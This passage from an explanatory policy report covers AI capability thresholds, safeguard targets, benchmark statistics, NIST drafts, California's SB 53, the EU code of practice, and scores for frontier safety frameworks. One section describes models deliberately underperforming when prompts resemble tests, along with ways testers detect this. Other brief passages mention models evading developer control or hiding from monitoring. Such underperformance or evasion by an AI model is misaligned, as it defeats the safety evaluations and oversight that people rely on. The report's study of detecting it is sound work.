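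The calculation also assumes that the uplift for a whole attempt equals the uplift measured on single tasks, which may not be true. If an attempt has three independent steps and the model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall uplift is 1.4³, or about 2.7, and the expected number of successes rises to 0.55. But if nearly every group fails at one step that the model doesn't help with, such as obtaining a particular material, the model could provide almost no overall uplift.

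Hong and colleagues also estimate an uplift of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is a better match for a complete attempt and gives 0.26 expected successes, with a range from 0.14 to 0.47, so the conclusion doesn't change. But even this sequence was simpler than a real attempt, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

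Uplift is also only one of three inputs. If the chance of success without a model were 5% instead of 2%, the central estimate would be 0.7 a year, far above the tolerance. The model might also lead more people to try. In the trial, a larger share of the participants with models started the tasks. If a similar effect raised the number of groups from ten to 15, the central estimate would rise from 0.28 to 0.42, even with the same uplift per attempt. A laboratory trial can't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, so that number has to come from intelligence agencies or guesswork.

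Schuett and colleagues recommended capability thresholds over risk estimates for release decisions because of much the same difficulty. The arithmetic is still worth doing, because the developer learns from it that a larger trial would narrow the uncertainty in one input but not the other two, and that its safeguards need to work well enough to cover the upper end of the range.

### Pairing what a model can do with what safeguards must do

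Campos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, propose a way to work out how effective safeguards have to be. A developer starts with a risk tolerance and uses it to set limits on two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator measures how well safeguards work, such as how often testers get past a filter. The developer pairs the limits, so that if a model reaches a given level of ability, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level of effectiveness. If they can't, development stops until they do.

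A fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must protect it at the third security level on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. In the pathogen example, suppose safeguards block some share of the groups from getting the model's help. Those groups succeed at the old rate of 2%, while the rest get the full uplift. The table gives the share that the safeguards would have to block.

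| Uplift without safeguards | Share to stop for a tolerance of 0.3 | Share to stop for a tolerance of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 2.62 | 69% | 94% |
| 4 | 83% | 97% |

To cover the upper end of the trial's interval, a developer would need safeguards that stop about seven groups in ten, or more than nine in ten under the stricter tolerance. A figure like this is more informative than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, because testers can check whether the filter stops seven attempts in ten. It also shows when a developer has loosened its safeguards but not its stated tolerance.

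The method requires a lot of knowledge that nobody has yet. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers survey experts in several rounds. For example, developers could ask which hacking task a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to the probability that criminals get malicious software into a large American company. The researchers concede in a footnote that such links between abilities and risks remain hard to establish. Critics can examine the number a survey produces, but the experts may all be wrong in the same direction, and a developer can choose which experts to ask.

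Like Saparning, they point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. They want AI developers to state their own risk tolerance until a regulator sets one. A developer's choice of safeguards already implies a tolerance, since it leaves some risk, but outsiders mostly can't work out how much.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

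OpenAI reached two of the three verdicts on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities, the level at which a model can attack many well-defended systems without a person's help. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said Astra was its first model at that level.

OpenAI acted before the later verdict. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. This follows the cautious rule, which treats uncertainty as a reason for more protection. It also fits the policy, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and a developer that waited for proof would have gone without them while it waited.

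OpenAI went from one verdict to the other in 25 days, which may have been easier because the subject was cyber security. Testers can build a well-defended network and see whether the model gets in, which comes very close to a real attack. One clear success of the right kind is strong evidence that the model has the ability. Nobody can run the equivalent test for an epidemic, so verdicts in biology depend on stand-ins such as a harmless virus and may stay uncertain for years.

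Two days after it classified Astra as Critical, OpenAI began to release the model to selected customers. Its policy allows this because it requires safeguards at the Critical level but doesn't ban release. OpenAI restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Once a company has determined that a model has a dangerous ability, the safety of the release depends on how well such restrictions work, which a key control indicator would measure. OpenAI's policy sets no numerical limit for this, so outsiders can know which threshold the model crossed without knowing how much protection was enough.

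### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Yet *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These statements are consistent because the threshold requires more than significant help. As currently worded, it requires a model to replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need. Suppose such a team needs five of these experts without the model but only four with it, and those four work twice as fast. Most people would call that significant uplift, but the team still needs the experts, so the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

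There is a reasonable case for a demanding threshold. A search engine also helps skilled biologists, and a threshold that every useful scientific tool crossed would not help a developer decide when to take more precautions. But the gap between "significantly uplift" and "functionally substitute" is large, and Anthropic's policy gives no number for any point between them. A model could become steadily more dangerous across that gap and still get the same verdict at each evaluation.

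Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding about uplift, since a reader who saw only the verdict would have thought the model much safer. Knowing that a model hasn't crossed a threshold is not enough to judge how dangerous it is. A reader also needs to know what the tests found and how far below the threshold the developer thinks the model is.

### When tests stop working

Tests become less informative as models approach a perfect score. Suppose three successive models score 191, 194 and 196 on the 200-question test. The newest might be far more helpful to a novice than the oldest, but the scores are too close to the maximum to show the difference. They are also too high for the developer to rule out that any of the models has crossed the threshold. The developer can write harder questions, but will have to do so again before long.

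Campos and colleagues expect that, beyond some level of ability, no capability test will be enough to show that a model poses no risk. Developers would then need evidence that a capable model won't cause harm, for example from methods that interpret its internal workings. In early 2025, when Campos and colleagues wrote, no such method offered a high level of assurance for large language models.

A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. An exam question about a pathogen doesn't much resemble a message from a confused amateur with a failed experiment. If the model does worse on the exam than it would when helping the amateur, a low score can't rule out a dangerous capability. A developer that trains a model to be unhelpful about weapons may inadvertently teach it to give vague answers to anything that looks like a weapons test.

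Testers can check in several ways whether a model is deliberately underperforming. They can compare its score with its score on equally difficult questions about harmless subjects, and treat a large gap as suspicious. They can retrain the model on some correct answers and see whether its score on the remaining questions rises more than that small amount of training would explain. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test. Keller and colleagues say it is an open question when this reasoning, or the model's internal activity, gives more reliable measurements than its answers.

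Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may recall them without being able to solve similar problems, and its score will be too high. The inflated score helps a company market the model as good at biology, but it gives the safety team a false alarm. This is less harmful than false reassurance, but it can still waste months and make colleagues less likely to believe the next warning.

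Perplexity avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using it, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds that all developers would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if choosing among eight equally likely options. The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result.

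Testers calculate perplexity from the probabilities a model assigns to text, not from its answers, so refusals and clumsy prompts matter less. Perplexity also changes smoothly and has no maximum score that every model soon reaches. But it is only distantly related to any particular harm. A small biology model trained on a larger model's answers might predict ordinary text rather badly and still greatly help someone make a pathogen. To compare their models, companies would also need to use the same test text and adjust for the different ways models divide text into tokens. Because perplexity is easy to measure, it might work as a trigger for closer testing.

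In the same statement, OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and proposes that developers should have to show they can monitor a model before they go beyond the first shared threshold. This would shift part of the burden from measuring a model's capabilities to measuring whether people can tell what it is doing.

### NIST's drafts on testing

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on how to run such tests properly, which CAISI released in January 2026. The draft applies to tests that a computer can run and mark without people, and is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Its practices cover deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

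The draft's advice on objectives would help the developer with the 200-question test. According to *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should begin by documenting the ability they want to assess and how they will use the result. The developer might write that it wants to assess knowledge of laboratory work with pathogens and will use the score to decide whether the model needs a trial with novices. That record would make it harder for the developer to present a score of 110 as proof that the model is safe.

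NIST followed this in February with AI 800-3, on statistics. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. This distinction can change whether a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 120 correct answers out of 200 (60%), and the model gets 110 (55%). The model is below the limit on these questions, but an attacker will ask different ones. If the 200 are a random sample of the questions that matter, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on that wider population runs from about 48% to 62%. This range includes the 60% limit, so the developer can't rule out that the model is above it in general.

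NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. Smith reports that they work best on structured tasks with answers a computer can verify, and less well when people are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Measuring how much a model helps novices clearly involves people, so a developer could follow AI 800-2 exactly and measure very well what its model knows without measuring what an amateur could do with it.

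On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft of SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February 2027. The title uses "SI" instead of "AI", as the president's order requires. Keller and colleagues had earlier listed as an open question how to test reproducibly whether AI helps people with physical tasks such as realistic laboratory work.

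Agreement on method would be particularly useful for uplift studies, because their results depend on so many of the evaluator's choices. The evaluator decides whether the control group may use older models, how much training participants get, how long they have, and whether partial progress counts. Two developers could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts about equally capable models. Government institutes are working internationally on common practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network with members from Kenya to South Korea completed its first guidance document on evaluation in July.

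## Laws and agreements that ask for standards and thresholds together

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a single document that describes both the standards they draw on and the thresholds they apply to their models. The law also makes it unlawful for them to ignore their own thresholds. Previously, a developer that did so faced mainly criticism.

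### Who SB 53 covers and what they must write

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

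A company can apply both tests without knowing what its model can do. The small biology model in the earlier example took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the law would not cover it, no matter how much it helped novices.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with its framework, which describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
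- defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
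- governing itself so that all of this happens
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

Third-party assessment, incident response and internal governance have close counterparts in the AI RMF. The items on thresholds and safeguards together form an "if-then" commitment.

SB 53 requires little on standards. It names neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001, and it doesn't require a certificate or a mapping. A developer that wrote "we consider relevant standards where they are useful" would arguably have described its approach. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that risk management standards bring well-developed terms and practices from fields such as aviation and medical devices, which frontier safety frameworks lack. But there is a case for leaving the choice open, because the standards for AI predate general-purpose models,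 and naming one might have tied developers to a text that barely covers their worst risks.

### A definition of catastrophe without a limit

SB 53 does not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities. A framework uses the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the developer may choose one tier or several.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is the closest it comes to setting a limit. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

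That is about half of a risk threshold, because it fixes the severity but not the likelihood. The statute also doesn't forbid releasing a model that poses such a risk. The lenient developer from the earlier example, which tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model contributes to 10,000 deaths, could put that limit in its framework, assess its model honestly, summarise the results and release the model.

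The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is better drafted than many company policies because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. Its review will be about which companies the law should cover, so it won't set the missing limit either.

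### What happens when a developer breaks its own framework

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the large-developer rules cover. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 120 on its 200-question weapons-knowledge test. If it releases a model that scores 150 without adding those safeguards, the attorney general has a simple case. The same release would have been lawful if the developer had set the limit at 160. If the limit had been "significant assistance" instead of a score, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that 150 correct answers were significant.

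This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds, an unfortunate effect for a transparency law. Other duties partly offset this. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement, even if its thresholds are vague. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

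A developer can also change the limit without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification. On one reading, it could raise its limit from 120 to 160, release the model the next day and publish the change a month later. A court might well reject this reading, since the public would still have been relying on the old text, but the statute doesn't address the point.

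The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The whistleblower provisions are fairly strong. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who complained monthly updates. But an engineer outside that group doesn't get the new protection, and a safety team may not know that a threshold was set too high.

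The weak enforcement was deliberate. Governor Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach". Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argues that a law based on what responsible developers already do will stop them from quietly abandoning those practices as competition intensifies. This is a real benefit, but the law preserves the practices only as the companies choose to describe them.

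### Two documents where there used to be one

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic says will remain voluntary and may go beyond or differ from legal requirements.

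The compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control, but version 3.4 of the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber, radiological or nuclear risks. The compliance framework probably covers these because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. In this respect it is broader than the voluntary policy, although the company presents the voluntary policy as its view of best practice.

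Anthropic's announcement of the compliance framework doesn't mention NIST or ISO. The company reports its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a separate page about its voluntary commitments.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as the company's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the European code of practice. It names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as standards that inform its approach and describes the company's security programme as "aligned with" four other ISO standards. It contains no item-by-item mapping to any of them. The next table compares its thresholds with those in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

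| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Nearly the same wording, as tiers 2 and 3 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not a tracked category | In scope, but tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats |
| Cyber | High and Critical levels | Similar wording, as tiers 2 and 3 |
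| AI research | High and Critical levels, with a comparison to the speed of progress in 2024 | Part of loss of control, without the comparison |
| Loss of control | Not a tracked category | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | In scope, but without tiers |

The legal document omits the most informative number in the voluntary policy, which is one-fifth of the time needed in 2024 to produce a new generation of model. Instead, a model reaches the top tier for loss of control if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide from monitoring. An outsider would find these criteria much harder to check than the number.

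OpenAI also writes that it decides in advance what test performance would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but the document doesn't give those levels. It commits OpenAI to withhold a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards bring the risk down. A lawyer could hold the company to this commitment, but would first have to establish what OpenAI considers acceptable. The document also explains that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

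SB 53 penalizes a developer that breaks its frontier AI framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each designated a separate compliance document as that framework, so the penalty probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could therefore sue a company that publicly described a safeguard it had never built, even if the description appeared outside its compliance document. The ban probably wouldn't apply to a company that only changed its mind about a voluntary plan.

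Google, Meta and xAI also revised their main safety policies in 2026. A footnote in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 refers readers to other companies' policies, including Anthropic's compliance framework, and to guidance from the UK government, METR and the Frontier Model Forum. In a separate voluntary report, published through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Google mentions the NIST AI RMF as one of the guidelines behind its taxonomy of AI risks. For severe risks, the company uses its own capability levels.

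*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced changes to these policies and found that Meta's version 2 added 57 commitments to those in version 1.1. xAI revised its policy in December 2025 and again in June 2026. The June revision made 44 changes that Zhu counts as material, and xAI published no account of any of them. If that policy is also xAI's frontier AI framework, the missing justification would be hard to reconcile with SB 53.

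### Does a justification tell readers what changed?

SB 53 addresses the worry that developers will loosen their own limits mainly by requiring them to justify changes. Zhu tested how much readers learn from the accounts of changes that companies already publish. He compared successive versions of the policies, listed each change to a commitment, and checked whether a reader of only the company's account would learn of it.

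The eight revisions with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 36% of them. For another 34%, they mentioned the general area that had changed but left out the substance or the direction. They didn't mention the remaining 30%. The share not clearly identified was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. There is no sign yet that the law has helped, but eight revisions are too few to rule it out. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did much of the coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases himself. Clear and partial announcements were particularly hard to distinguish consistently.

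Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly by a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Compliance documents can make changes to a company's commitments harder to follow. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved commitments on security audits into its compliance framework, but its explanation of the rewrite didn't mention the connection. The move may have strengthened those commitments, since a court can now enforce them. But Anthropic has withdrawn three of the four versions of the framework it released between December 2025 and July 2026, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the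 old texts.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. In the weapons-knowledge example, "we updated our biology threshold in light of new evidence" might pass as a justification, but the list would have to state that the limit had gone up from 120 to 160. This reform would take little effort and wouldn't restrict what companies may decide, and it is hard to think of a good objection to it.

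### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the small biology model would exceed it if it counted as general-purpose.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to maintain a framework much like the one in SB 53, but it is more specific about limits. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on what a model can do. Before they proceed, they must determine whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty.

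An example framework from METR (2025) shows how much a signatory has to write. Besides the tiers, it covers when the developer expects its models to reach higher tiers, the qualifications and resources of testing teams, and how to choose and run rigorous tests. The forecasts are useful because they make it harder for a developer to claim that its safeguards were on schedule when a model reaches a tier much earlier than predicted.

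OpenAI's governance framework describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but they contain no numbers. The top cyber tier refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a tester would have to decide how many systems count as "many". The signatory also still chooses what is acceptable.

Europe's advantage over California is mostly in supervision. According to Zhu, signatories must reassess their framework at least once a year, attach a changelog explaining how and why they made each update, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office therefore does not need a whistleblower to get the text. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act's duties on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared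 with $1 million per violation in California.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed that June would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That standard was still vague, but under it a court could have ruled that a release was too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own policy. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The final law lets developers set their own thresholds. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days that SB 53 normally allows.

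CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found the same pattern more widely. The most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law match what the industry already does.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) groups Illinois's legislation with California's and New York's as the start of a common baseline. The Illinois measure, SB 315, goes further on verification by adding outside audits, which addresses the complaint that California relies on tips. An auditor could ask for the weapons-knowledge test report, compare the result of 150 with the published limit of 120, and record a breach even if no employee had reported it.

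The audits don't add a measurable limit, so the auditor would find nothing wrong if the developer had set its limit at 190. Legislators have begun to address the quality of outside assessments separately. OpenAI, where Lehane is chief global affairs officer, supports two California bills on the subject: AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors, and SB 813, on infrastructure for independent safety assessments. It also wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on capabilities. Such rules could give every developer the same threshold, which none of the state laws does.

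### When a voluntary framework becomes a legal defence

Some states make it easier for a company to defend a lawsuit if it uses a general risk management framework, but don't require companies to use one.

Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205 of 2024, was the best-known example. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as tools that influence hiring, whereas SB 53 covers frontier models, as Latham & Watkins notes. Dhiman explains that following either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 could support an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. The company also had to have discovered and corrected the violation. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so companies that adopted the AI RMF to qualify for this defence can no longer rely on it.

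The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A defendant isn't liable if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation in other ways, including user feedback or adversarial testing.

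A framework remains formally voluntary when a legal defence depends on following it, because ignoring it breaks no law. In practice, how voluntary it is depends on the cost of being sued. Suppose a firm faces a 5% yearly chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $2 million, and the defence would halve its expected loss. The defence is then worth $50,000 a year. The firm's lawyers will recommend following the framework if doing so costs $40,000, but may not if it costs $80,000. A small firm at low risk of a lawsuit has a real choice, but a large company that regulators watch closely has much less of one.

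A legal defence also changes the framework's purpose. NIST didn't write the AI RMF as a checklist, but a court needs something very like one to decide whether a company "substantially complies". The retail chain that used 24 subcategories might have chosen them sensibly, but its lawyers would probably want it to document the other 48 too, whether or not this helped any applicant. The defence could spread good practice to firms that would otherwise have done nothing, but also add paperwork at firms already doing the important parts.

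Texas also relies on the "most recent version" of NIST's text. This keeps the defence up to date, but NIST can then change what a Texan defendant has to show by editing a document it describes as voluntary. A company could also qualify for the defence with a very high risk tolerance, as long as it met the other conditions.

SB 53 contains a stricter version of the same idea, for incident reports only. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. Until the developer revokes that declaration, failing to meet the document's standards violates California law, even if the document is only guidance.

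### The White House accord

The main federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026).

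SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor, so the accord could make a difference if the companies appoint capable ones and publish their findings. But an auditor who checks internal controls, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, judges a process rather than how much risk the company accepts.

The accord might gain some legal force through California's SB 53. A large frontier developer that announces an independent audit of its catastrophic risk controls has made a public statement about how it manages those risks. If the audit never took place, or covered much less than the company implied, the attorney general could sue under SB 53 for a misleading statement, even though the company had no duty to promise the audit.

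## Evidence on whether the frameworks work

Legislators in California and Europe require safety frameworks because they expect the frameworks to make AI development safer. This assumes that companies adopt the frameworks, that they keep the promises in them, and that harm falls as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. A developer could publish a strict framework and ignore it, or follow one whose thresholds are so high that no model ever reaches them. Even if harm fell after every developer had adopted a framework, the cause might be something else, such as better computer security at the organisations that attackers target.

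### Adoption

Fewer than one in 50 of the large companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data publicly cite the AI RMF. This share is a lower bound on use, because a company can use the framework without citing it publicly. Firms that sell compliance software or certification have an interest in reporting higher shares, and their figures are unproven unless they publish the sample and the question they asked. A survey of a vendor's own customers would be a poor guide to other companies, since those customers sought help with compliance.

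Frontier safety frameworks are easier to count because companies publish them. Twelve companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Adoption is therefore high among the leading American developers and much less consistent among their Chinese competitors.

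### What the frontier frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. To find out how much the twelve frameworks promise, Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, scored them against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally towards the overall score:

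- risk identification: how the company finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and what measurable limits follow from that
- risk treatment: which safeguards it uses, and how it checks that they still work
- risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

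Each framework received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if the company didn't mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary treatment. A score of 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three dimensions, then two more reviewed their work. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

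Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The results by dimension were:

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |

The median is the middle of the twelve companies' scores. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision for every criterion. Suppose three companies are scored on two criteria. The first scores 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 50%, and the third 10% on both. Their averages are 50%, 30% and 10%, so the median is 30%. The best scores on the two criteria are 90% and 50%, so the peer ceiling is 70%, well above any of the three companies' averages.

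The gap between the columns is widest for governance. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while ten of the other eleven companies scored zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines have had such arrangements for decades, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is getting AI companies to adopt them. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Govern function of the AI RMF also cover much of this.

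The last row, the most relevant to measurable thresholds, covers whether a company states how much risk it will accept, turns that into limits on capabilities and safeguards, justifies those limits, and stops if it can't meet them. No company stated both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no probability. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% on numerical limits for safeguards against misuse.

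The 28% ceiling in this row is probably too low. It combines the companies' best provisions, so it should exceed OpenAI's own score of 28% if another company beat OpenAI on any criterion. G42 scored 90% for describing the security its models need at each level of capability, while OpenAI scored 10%. Elsewhere, the review gives the ceiling for this row as 30%. The overall ceiling of 51% is the average of the four rows' ceilings, so it is probably too low as well.

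The medians don't have this problem, and the main conclusion still holds. Stelling and colleagues think good methods for analysing frontier risks may not exist yet. No developer offered a numerical limit for its misuse filters that a competitor could have copied.

### Objections to scoring documents

A framework is a poor record of what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a short framework would score badly and that a careless company with a long one could score well. They add that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits.

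The scores also depend much more on whether a provision exists than on how good it is. The lenient developer from the earlier example would score well on risk tolerance because it states both a probability and a severity, while a much more cautious developer that promised only to keep risk "acceptable" would score poorly.

Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. This review gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that assesses more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. This review's criteria come from SaferAI's own proposal, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which finished third. The team disclosed this and published its reasoning, so readers can check the scores.

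Scoring the frameworks still seems defensible, because outsiders have to work with the written document. A regulator can't enforce a sensible habit that the company never wrote down, and penalties under SB 53 depend on the framework's text. This suggests reading the scores as a measure of accountability rather than safety. Stelling and colleagues reach a similar view, finding that the frameworks work better for companies' own learning than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

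The scores also go out of date quickly. By September 2026, at least six of the twelve companies had revised their frameworks. Anthropic's score, for example, is based on the version it had before it dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did.

### Weaker promises

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost points. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the final version that August, it dropped the outside testing and the draft's specific capability thresholds, and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft thresholds.

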